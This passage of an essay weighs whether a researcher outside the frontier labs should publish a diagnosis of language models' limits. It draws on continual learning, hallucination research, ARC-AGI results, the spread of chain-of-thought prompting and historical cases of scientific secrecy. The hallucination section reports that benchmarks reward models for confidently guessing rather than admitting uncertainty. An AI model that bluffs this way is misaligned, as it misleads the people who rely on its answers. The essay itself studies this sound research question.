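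A lab doesn't have to go through the levels in order. It can fund a project that its leaders consider a sideline, and one of its engineers may understand the cause of a limitation before any manager thinks the limitation is important. In February 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Meta kept building them, so the conviction of one of its most senior scientists did not determine the company's main direction. Anyone who claims that a lab knows something therefore has to say who in the lab knows it and whether that person makes decisions there.

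### The AAAI survey

The bare conclusion that scaling up language models is unlikely to achieve AGI was common among AI researchers by early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025) surveyed its community for a study of the future of the field, and 475 people responded. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling up language models "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. The survey question, as quoted by Fortune, was about "scaling up current approaches", which also covers other methods. The headline is still a fair inference, because someone who doubts all the current approaches together presumably doubts language models alone.

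The survey is weak evidence about staff at frontier labs. Two-thirds of the respondents gave a university as their main affiliation, and about a fifth were students. Nineteen per cent, or about 90 of the 475, worked in corporate research, which includes many companies that don't train frontier models. About 114 respondents (24 per cent) did not call success unlikely, and every corporate respondent could have been among them without changing the headline figure. I doubt that happened, but only a breakdown by employer could rule it out.

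Respondents could also skip topics. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other AI systems with bodies. If a share in that range chose to answer the AGI questions, the 76 per cent figure comes from roughly 150 to 260 people.

The doubters did not share a diagnosis either. Of those asked, 62 per cent said that at least half of human-level reasoning would have to come from symbolic methods, the older kind of AI built on explicit rules. Three-quarters of those who answered the questions on embodiment thought that having a body was important for the future of AI research. These views would lead a lab to different work, on symbolic methods or on robotics.

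So the survey makes it very hard to argue that a lab hasn't heard the claim that "language models won't scale to AGI". The people running the lab may still not believe it, and the survey gives no agreed reason why they should. The survey is also more than a year and a half old, and both the models and the respondents' opinions may have changed a good deal since.

### Continual learning: who said it first

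The labs knew that continual learning was a problem before June 2025, when Patel's widely read essay called it a huge bottleneck.

Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. In 2017 Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting by making the weights that matter most for old tasks harder to change. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, was a co-author. In December 2024 Google researchers published Titans, a design in which the main model stays frozen while it runs, but a small memory module updates its own weights when the input is surprising. In March 2025, three months before Patel's essay appeared, the AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously among the shortcomings of current systems, as The Decoder reported.

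He did add the claim that this one problem stands between language models and AGI and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. Two months later, in August 2025, Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a solution in 2026. Anthropic was therefore aware of the criticism, and Amodei's mention of evidence suggests that somebody there had run experiments. But neither he nor Douglas described a mechanism or accepted that the problem was a serious obstacle.

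OpenAI's view is harder to determine. Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel in November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founding members, said he expected a major change to the algorithms and thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away from continual learning. Both had left the company by then, so their remarks are poor evidence of what its current staff believe.

Some well-informed people have heard the criticism and think it is a distraction. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't leave alone, and expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from it without separate work on the problem. He doesn't work at a frontier lab, but a research manager at one who shared his opinion could know the criticism well and still assign nobody to work on it.

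A lab's spending may be a better guide to its beliefs than interviews are. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that labs buy large numbers of practice environments where models rehearse particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. A model that could soon learn on the job wouldn't need them, so he concludes that the labs expect their models to keep learning poorly after release.

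He also raises the objection that teaching a common skill once in training is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but thinks it fails for skills specific to one company, which make up much of most jobs. I find the inference weaker than he does. A lab that expected to solve continual learning in 18 months would still want to sell something in the meantime, and it might buy the same environments.

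### What *Nested Learning* explains and leaves open

Google's paper on nested learning is the clearest public case of a lab funding work on this limitation and proposing an explanation. Behrouz and colleagues built a memory system from a chain of feedforward blocks, each updated on its own schedule. For example, the first block might update every 500 tokens and the last every 8,000. The last block accumulates corrections over 8,000 tokens before changing its weights, so it may still hold knowledge that the first has overwritten. In some versions, training also links the blocks' starting weights so that lost knowledge can return to the first block.

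In one of their experiments, models learned two languages with few speakers, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context and then translated them into English. An ordinary model managed each language separately but did much worse when it learned one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory did almost as well on both in sequence as the ordinary model had done on each alone.

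That is a real improvement on a small scale. The largest model Behrouz and colleagues trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, and for some other tests they adapted existing models of up to 8 billion. They say catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general and regard it as a natural consequence of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to drop something to take in anything new. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results might be enough for continual learning, he said it was possible, "but I doubt that".

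Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was less impressed. "The idea was already around," he told Transformer, and he thought the method probably just made the model forget a little less. He sees a different gap, which is that people still prepare the data for these models, whereas a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own data from experience and work out what problem it was trying to solve. If he is right, Google was funding work on the limitation but had at most part of the explanation for it.

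A researcher can compare her own diagnosis with this record. Every lab already knows that frozen weights are a limitation. People have known about overwriting since the 1980s, and Liu said in print in January 2026 that models can't decide for themselves what is worth learning. Her diagnosis might be new if it named a particular kind of knowledge that blocks updating at different speeds will still lose, and explained why.

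Even when critics identify a real gap, researchers may soon fill it. Behrouz and colleagues wrote that the brain stores memories in two stages, one during or just after the experience and one later, when it replays recent events, and that they would address only the first. A reader who privately decided in December 2025 that replay was the missing piece could fairly have claimed to be ahead of the paper. In 2026, Behrouz and Mirrokni, with a new co-author, published *Language Models Need Sleep*, in which the model rehearses offline.

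### Hallucination: explained but not cured

Hallucination, in which a model confidently states plausible falsehoods, is a useful second case because a lab's own staff published a detailed explanation of it while it was still common. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) has four authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI. Its explanation differs from a popular account among critics, that language models only predict the next word and so have no concern for truth.

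Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns the initial training on text, and it compares producing true statements with the easier job of recognising them. Suppose somebody turns the model into a true-or-false classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability, and tests it on an even mixture of true and false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

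error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying − two correction terms.

The first correction is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is small for a question such as a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The second measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, and they argue that it is also small after this stage. If the classifier is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the model should therefore make errors nearly 20 per cent of the time.

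Some facts are impossible to classify because they follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This result doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time or on the transformer architecture, so the popular account gives the wrong mechanism, or at least one the proof doesn't need.

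The second part explains why hallucination persists after later training, which often aims to reduce it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". A developer who tunes a model for such tests is training it to guess confidently when it doesn't know the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

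"Why Language Models Hallucinate" doesn't claim that all of its findings are new. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala had published the result about facts that appear only once in training data, building on a statistical method from 1953, and others had already noticed that right-or-wrong grading fails to measure hallucination. An outsider who independently reached the same diagnosis in early 2025 and kept it secret for fear of helping OpenAI would have been withholding something that an OpenAI employee had partly published the year before.

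The case also shows that an unfixed failure is weak evidence about what a lab understands. The newest models still hallucinated when the paper appeared. Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to incentives, though from outside it might have looked like ignorance. A model that expressed uncertainty would score worse on the benchmarks that everyone compares, so they want the people who run the main benchmarks to change the scoring. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough.

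A paper by three employees doesn't establish that the people who train OpenAI's products agreed with it. Its explanation may also be incomplete, because the proof gives a minimum for errors and not a full list of causes. An earlier survey that the paper cites lists at least nine other causes, from overconfidence to a first error that leads to more.

### When a lab ignores what it has heard

None of this shows that the labs are keeping up with every limitation critics can identify. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in an outside store of documents before it answers, is a partial remedy for models' fixed knowledge. Researchers at Meta, a frontier lab, invented, tested and published it in 2020, but the industry was slow to adopt it. Transformer reports that it mostly interested academics at first, because companies were too busy making models bigger. Now nearly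 everyone uses it.

Ruthenis's argument about groupthink would predict this neglect. The neglect also supports his worry that publishing can be hazardous even when the idea is old, because in 2020 the companies didn't believe that retrieval deserved their attention. But the example can also be read as evidence against that worry, since the idea was already public and publication alone didn't get companies to use it.

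### What secrecy does to an outsider's judgement

Labs don't publish everything they find, so a researcher can overestimate how new her idea is. She may search the literature, find nothing and conclude that she is first, even though a team at one of the labs has already tried it.

The less often a group publishes its findings, the less a failed literature search shows about what the group knows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some academic group has found her mechanism, and a 90 per cent chance that such a group would have published it. If she finds no paper, the chance that an academic group has found it falls to about 9 per cent. If she gives a lab the same 50 per cent chance but thinks it would publish only 20 per cent of the time, finding no paper lowers the chance only to about 44 per cent. These figures are invented, but labs do publish less readily than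 academics, so her search is much better evidence about what universities know than about what a lab such as Anthropic knows.

Secrecy can also lead her to underrate her idea. Amodei's remark about evidence might reflect a working method, or an encouraging result on a small model that failed at larger sizes. Executives have reasons to sound confident, since forecasts of imminent AGI help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware, as Fortune notes. If she believes such hints, she may publish a mechanism thinking the labs already have it when none of them does.

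"The labs already know" could mean that at least one lab knows or that all of them do. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that each of four labs already has her explanation, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has it is then 76 per cent, while the chance that all four do is less than 1 per cent. If only one has it, publication would still inform the other three.

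Frontier labs probably don't learn about limitations independently of one another, because staff change jobs and talk. Patel observes that no lab has kept a large lead for long, and suggests that poaching, rumour or reverse engineering may be the reason. If he is right, other labs are likely to learn what one lab knows before long. But this is a guess, and rivals could also keep pace by finding the same things separately.

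### Checks to make before assuming novelty

A researcher outside the labs can't settle whether they already know about a limitation, but she can improve on her first impression by searching the literature. She should start by describing the mechanism in two or three sentences without naming the problem, because a search for "continual learning" will return thousands of papers that share her topic but have nothing to do with her idea. She is looking for papers that identify the same cause and draw the same prediction from it about when a model will fail.

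The same cause may go by several names. Someone who searched only for "continual learning in language models" could easily miss a 1987 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut on "fast weights", which belongs to the literature on learning at two speeds. Behrouz and colleagues cite it, so one efficient way to find such work is to start with the newest lab paper on the limitation and follow its references. The baselines in that paper's experiments also show which rival remedies the lab has at least tried.

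Job advertisements and staff moves are good evidence of what a lab funds. If a lab hires four specialists in memory consolidation, it is working on memory. The specialists' earlier papers show what they believed when they arrived, but not whether they were right or still believe it.

Patents give more detail about the mechanism, because an application has to describe how the invention works. Applications usually become public about 18 months after filing, so a search in October 2026 mostly finds ideas from before the spring of 2025. Companies also patent some inventions they never use and keep others secret.

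An executive who says in an interview that his company is excited about memory has shown that it knows about the problem and perhaps that it is funding work on it. The researcher should look for a causal claim, such as a statement that models forget because of a particular feature of training, and for the experiment behind it. By that standard, she can learn almost nothing about her own idea from Amodei's and Douglas's remarks.

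She could also ask someone who has worked at a lab, though a former employee may be bound by a confidentiality agreement, and a specific enough question reveals her idea. Typing the mechanism into a lab's chatbot sends it to one of the companies she is worried about, so searching with an ordinary search engine and a library is safer, though slower.

If none of this turns up the idea, she has to consider that it may be missing from the record because it doesn't work. Beren warned that academics seldom publish their failures, and labs have even less reason to. Finding nothing should therefore make her more confident that the mechanism is new but less confident that it is correct, and the hazard argument holds only if it is both.

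## Whether a published diagnosis changes what researchers work on

Even if a mechanism is correct and new to every lab, publishing it won't bring AGI closer unless someone acts on it. AI researchers have acted quickly on some published ideas and slowly on others, and have mostly ignored at least one that was widely read.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is probably the best-promoted diagnosis of this kind. Chollet, then at Google, argued that a high score on a task shows little about a system's intelligence, because developers with unlimited training data can raise its skill as much as they like. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that standard the AI systems of 2019 did badly, since they couldn't handle situations that differed much from their training.

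He published a test alongside the argument, and called goals and benchmarks "among the most potent drivers of scientific progress". Each puzzle in the test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts at applying it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

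Progress was slow for more than four years. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by having a computer try huge numbers of short programs. No entry based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, passed 1 per cent. After two more contests, the record in early 2024 was only 33 per cent.

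In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85 per cent. Nobody did, but within five months the record rose to 55.5 per cent. Many of the best teams used test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. Models that predicted the answer grid without this step never scored above 11 per cent.

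A month after the contest closed, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) notes that OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

ARC Prize introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The winning entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 per cent by itself. A *harness* written by the company Poetiq, which is software that gives the model a task and handles its replies, raised the score to 54 per cent and the cost of each puzzle from $0.81 to $31. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

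ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score on a level is the square of its efficiency relative to a person's, so a model that takes ten times as many moves as a person gets 1 per cent. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on 24 July.

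On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

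The scores behind the rise from 0.5 per cent are not exactly comparable, even with the Standard harness. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new default prompt that invited models to carry notes forward, and said it would not retest the earlier models.

### The argument, the prize and the number

Chollet's argument was public from 2019, so it can't by itself explain the burst of activity in 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the prize money had grown from $20,000 to $1.1 million by then. Many people in AI also first heard of the test in June 2024, when Chollet discussed it on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Although the prize money was 55 times larger, the number of teams rose by only 57 per cent, from 913 to 1,430.

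Better models explain some of the higher scores. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reached 43 per cent on a similar set of hidden puzzles with a method nobody could have used in 2020. He had GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples.

Competitors also didn't have to accept the diagnosis to compete for the prize. The 2020 winner used brute force, and that year's entries together solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that many of the puzzles were poor tests of intelligence.

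The prize changed what small companies worked on. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven efforts by organisations with more than $1 million in funding, and were surprised that start-ups changed their plans for a benchmark. They also say that several large labs began internal projects, but they don't name the labs.

It is less clear that the diagnosis changed the frontier labs' main research. Chollet had long recommended using neural networks to guide a search through possible programs. He guessed that o3 does something similar by searching through possible chains of reasoning. But o3's steps are in ordinary language, so another model has to judge them, whereas a computer can run a program and check the result. The labs were probably already moving toward this kind of search. Chollet also pointed out that Demis Hassabis had hinted at such work at DeepMind in June 2023, a year before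 the big prize.

The ARC-AGI benchmark gave AI labs a score to advertise. OpenAI presented o3's score at a public event with ARC Prize, and by the end of 2025 four frontier labs were reporting ARC-AGI results when they released models. A company can want a good score without agreeing with Chollet about intelligence.

The clearest case of a lab acting on a published criticism came in July 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game to find where the models went wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says this analysis inspired staff to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8 per cent on the official test. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history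 grew long. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every model's official score to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results with both kinds of harness.

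In this case, OpenAI acted on the observed failure and found its own explanation for it. Withholding the mechanism may therefore not be enough to make publishing a failure safe, although OpenAI changed only two settings and didn't need a new theory of learning.

Chollet wants to speed up progress towards AGI, and he supported his diagnosis with a test, a large prize and a lot of publicity. A safety researcher who explains a limitation in a forum post, with none of these, should expect far fewer researchers to take up her diagnosis.

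### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning took about four years to go from a hobbyist's trick to a major product, although anyone with access to a large model could try it. In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure that ran on GPT-3, noticed that its characters did arithmetic better when asked to explain their steps. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it produces, so writing out the steps lets it do more calculation and reread its earlier results.

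The players swapped examples online, but a few striking examples don't show how often a trick works. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. When they put eight worked examples in the prompt, the score of the largest model they tested, PaLM, rose from about 18 to 57 per cent on a set of school maths problems. Four months later another group got much of the benefit by adding only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

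In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* describes this approach as a harness that began outside OpenAI and was then developed inside the company under the names Q* and Strawberry. It predicts that labs will build other good ideas from outside into their own models in the same way.

The trick took 18 months to become a research result, and o1 came 32 months after that. A hobbyist with a good set of test questions might have shortened the first period, but Wei and colleagues found that smaller models gained little or nothing from the trick, so few people in 2020 had a model that could have shown the effect. The second period was probably due more to the difficulty of training a model like o1 than to disbelief, because researchers had adopted the prompt almost at once.

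### LeCun's alternative

In June 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which contained both a diagnosis and a remedy. LeCun argued that intelligent machines need a model of the world to predict the results of their actions, and that predicting every detail of the future is wasteful because much of it is unpredictable. For example, a system watching a road shouldn't have to predict how each leaf will move.

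His remedy was a *joint embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network makes an abstract summary of the input the system has received, and a second summarises the part it has not yet received. A third network learns to predict the second summary from the first, so it can ignore the leaves. To act, the system predicts the summary that each of several possible actions would lead to and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost.

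The paper was widely read, and Meta built image and video versions of the proposed approach. But the leading labs, including Meta, kept building their main products from language models. In late 2025, LeCun left Meta to start a company based on his approach.

A developer could try step-by-step prompting by typing a sentence, whereas LeCun was asking labs to replace the core of their systems. His proposal had no experiments, and no score showed that it beat language models at anything the labs sold. The labs may also have read the paper carefully and concluded that he was wrong. The proposal's poor uptake doesn't show which explanation is right, and labs might have responded the same way to a correct diagnosis.

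### How long ideas can go unnoticed

Citation researchers call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then becomes important. Qing Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, measured this for 22 million papers using a *beauty coefficient*. To calculate it, they plot a paper's citations per year and draw a straight line from its first year to its most-cited year. For each year in between, they subtract the actual citations from the line's value and divide the result by that year's citations (or by one, if it has none). The coefficient is the sum of these yearly values.

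A paper whose yearly citations rise by two each year has a coefficient of zero, because it never falls below the line. Another paper, published in 2000, might get no citations until 2010, its best year, when it gets 20. The line rises by two a year, so the gaps from 2001 to 2009 are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, which add up to 90.

Earlier studies, which used arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper had to go unnoticed, found that sleeping beauties were rare. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the most extreme cases became important outside the field in which they were published. This fits Byrnes's worry that an idea in theoretical neuroscience might go unnoticed until somebody in machine learning finds a use for it.

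These figures don't show how likely lab researchers are to ignore a correct diagnosis. Papers that never became widely cited aren't counted as sleeping beauties, however good they were. Citations can also lag behind use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis is one of the extreme cases, but statisticians had used the method for decades before the paper's citations rose sharply.

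### What makes uptake likely

The author's reputation seems to matter less than one might expect. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman were not famous when they began using test-time training on Chollet's puzzles in 2023, but their score gave other teams a reason to copy them. They didn't need to publish their 2024 code, because other teams invented their own versions. LeCun had as much standing as anyone in the field but persuaded few labs.

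A quick first experiment seems to matter most, especially if it produces a number that people already care about. A sceptical reader can run it in an afternoon and see whether the idea helps, without trusting the author. Ruthenis expects arguments to influence the labs gradually, but an experiment that works can change what researchers work on much faster.

How easily a method fits into existing systems also matters. In 2024 Chollet and colleagues predicted that every frontier AI system would adopt program search and related methods within two years, but that test-time training would take longer to reach products because it is harder to integrate. These cases are few, and they are well known partly because most of them led to results, so they can't show how much each factor matters.

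The same evidence can support two premises of the hazard argument: that a researcher's private diagnosis is correct, and that other people would act on it if she published it. If she has an easy test that supports her mechanism, she has more reason to think it is correct, and others have more reason to act on it. If she has only an argument, she should be less sure of both premises. The diagnoses most worth withholding are therefore likely to be ones she could demonstrate.

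### How many readers could act

The cost of trying a remedy also determines who can try it. Some remedies would require training a frontier model in a new way, which only a few companies can afford. A university group could try others by adjusting an existing model for a few thousand dollars.

ARC Prize shows how much people can do cheaply. Entrants in the 2024 contest had 12 hours on a single graphics processor, or about $10 of computing. One prize-winning system in 2025 had only 76,000 parameters. It started from random weights for each puzzle, took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card, and solved 20 per cent of one set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. By contrast, ARC Prize estimated that o3's best run on 100 puzzles cost $456,000, excluding training.

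Suppose five labs could try an expensive remedy, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so after reading about it. The chance that at least one tries it is 41 per cent. If 1,000 university groups could try a cheap remedy, and each has only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one tries it is 99 per cent. These examples are invented, and the calculations assume that readers decide independently. Groupthink would make the 99 per cent figure much lower.

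A university experiment may also fail to convince the labs. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the top paper prize in 2025, scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters. That score is remarkable for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the method would improve a general-purpose model thousands of times larger. Somebody will probably try a remedy that costs little, but an expensive one is more likely to have an immediate effect if a lab tries it.

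### AI systems that read the literature

Some evidence already supports Ruthenis's worry that a language model could search old posts for overlooked ideas. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, objected that the model had found already published solutions he hadn't known about. Although the announcement embarrassed OpenAI, the model had done an impressive literature search.

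*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers and others, describes a larger attempt on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. The project addressed 13 of them, eight by finding an existing solution. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. People still had to check the answers, and of the 200 candidate solutions that experts graded, 137 were fundamentally flawed.

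An Erdős problem specifies exactly what to look for, and an expert can usually tell whether a proof works by reading it. But reading an old forum post isn't enough to settle whether it explains why language models fall short. Chollet and colleagues argue that current AI reasoning systems can reliably automate a task when they have enough knowledge of the subject and a way to check the result. A searchable archive of old posts provides some of the knowledge, but the result can be checked only if somebody has built a test for the limitation.

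Obscurity offers much less protection where such a test exists. At $10 of computing per idea, the cost of an entry in the 2024 contest, a lab could try 10,000 old ideas for $100,000, less than a quarter of the estimated cost of o3's best run. The lab would first need AI systems that could turn a vague post into working code, and it would miss any idea that helps only in very large models.

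## How long silence would delay discovery

If the labs would use the researcher's mechanism once they had it, her silence delays them at most until somebody else works it out. Nobody can know in advance how long that will take, but a simple model shows what it depends on.

### A model of the wait

Suppose five groups are looking for the mechanism, and each finds it at a rate of 0.1 a year, or roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. Their combined rate r is 0.5 a year, so the expected wait until one of them finds it is 1/r, or two years. With fifty such groups, r is 5 and the expected wait is about ten weeks. This calculation assumes that the groups work independently and that none gets closer as time passes.

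Two years is the average time to discovery, but there is a 39 per cent chance that somebody finds the mechanism within the first year and an 8 per cent chance that nobody has found it after five years.

She should also subtract the time that labs take to use a published idea. Suppose they would need nine months to read her paper, believe it and build on it, whereas a lab that made the discovery itself would start at once. Publishing would then bring the idea into use about 15 months sooner instead of two years. The exact average is e^(−ru)/r, where u is the lag in years. This comes to between 16 and 17 months, because a lab will sometimes find the mechanism within the nine months anyway, in which case publishing changes nothing. With fifty groups, the same formula gives less than two days. If the next finder is another outsider who publishes, the labs need nine months in either case, so silence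 delays their use of the idea by the full wait for that discovery.

She won't know r, but she can learn about it by waiting. Suppose she starts by thinking that 0.5 and 5 are equally likely. At the higher rate, a year without a discovery would be very rare, so after one such year she could be 99 per cent sure of the lower rate. This works only if she would have heard about a discovery, and a lab might not announce one.

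However long others take to find a researcher's idea, her silence delays AGI only if that idea is the bottleneck. Suppose AGI also needs a second idea, which somebody will find in three years. If she stays silent and somebody else finds hers in two years, AGI is still at least three years away, just as it would be if she published today. But this assumes that people can look for the second idea without having the first. If they can't, the three years begin only when the first idea comes out, and her silence delays AGI by the full two years.

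In practice the second idea might turn up early, leaving hers as the only one missing. If both waits are random, averaging two years for her idea and three for the other, it takes 3.8 years on average for both to arrive. Publishing hers cuts that to three, so her silence delays discovery by about ten months on average. Andrej Karpathy guesses that continual learning is several big papers away. If he is right, any single paper is less likely to be the bottleneck.

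### How often people find the same thing

Sociologists have long doubted that discoveries depend on particular people. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton (1961), in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, drew on 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine.

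Such lists leave out discoveries made by only one person, so they can't show how common those are. In *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1963) suggested a way to estimate this by imagining 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples are reached for by nobody, 368 by one person, 184 by two and 61 by three. The last two numbers are close to Merton's. If discovery works like this, 58 per cent of discovered ideas have only one discoverer.

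That is less encouraging for someone hoping to keep an idea to herself now that far more people in AI are looking for the same ideas. If an average of three researchers found each idea, only 16 per cent of the ideas found would have a single finder.

None of these counts measures how far apart the discoveries came. In *Scooped!*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied races in structural biology, where scientists deposit their results in a shared database before publishing them. The deposits show when two teams were working out the same protein's structure without seeing each other's results. The team that lost the race was only about 2.5 per cent less likely to publish, so if the winners had kept quiet, the losers would nearly always have published much the same thing. But biologists know which proteins they want to study and have standard ways of doing it, while someone looking for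 the reason language models fall short has no such list.

### When one person can publish alone

The delay also depends on what others who find the mechanism decide. Suppose five people have each found it, and each has a 90 per cent chance of recognising that publishing it would do harm. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 41 per cent. If they could decide together by majority vote, the chance of publication would be less than 1 per cent.

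Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, it happens more often than it should, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. They propose a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this and points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle.

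Given the unilateralist's curse, a researcher who suspects that others have had her idea and held back should be slower to trust her own wish to publish. But her silence also achieves less, because the idea stays unpublished only until the least cautious of them publishes it.

Physicists faced this problem in 1939, just after the discovery that uranium nuclei can split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such results from Germany. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", but he later agreed to accept the majority's decision. A group in Washington promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists supported the plan.

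That left Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already reported that fission releases neutrons. The team doubted that everyone would keep the pact and feared losing credit and funding. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that the important facts were already leaking out in America. Joliot cabled back, "question studied my opinion is to publish now". About two weeks later *Nature* printed his team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Weart says this report prompted officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

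The true number is about 2.5. The American group that included Fermi and Szilard, which published its papers after the plan failed, had come closer with an estimate of about two. The figure that prompted these programmes was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was. An inaccurate diagnosis can still bring work forward if it is right about where to look.

### The graphite measurement

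Szilard had more success the next year. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was very low, which meant that graphite might work. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, also asked him to.

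In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in graphite in Germany and concluded that it was too high for use in a reactor. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never got enough of. Weart writes that publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and got 7.7 millibarns (a unit for how likely a nucleus is to absorb a passing neutron) for Bothe's graphite and 4.1 for the best American graphite of 1942. Most of the difference came from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly.

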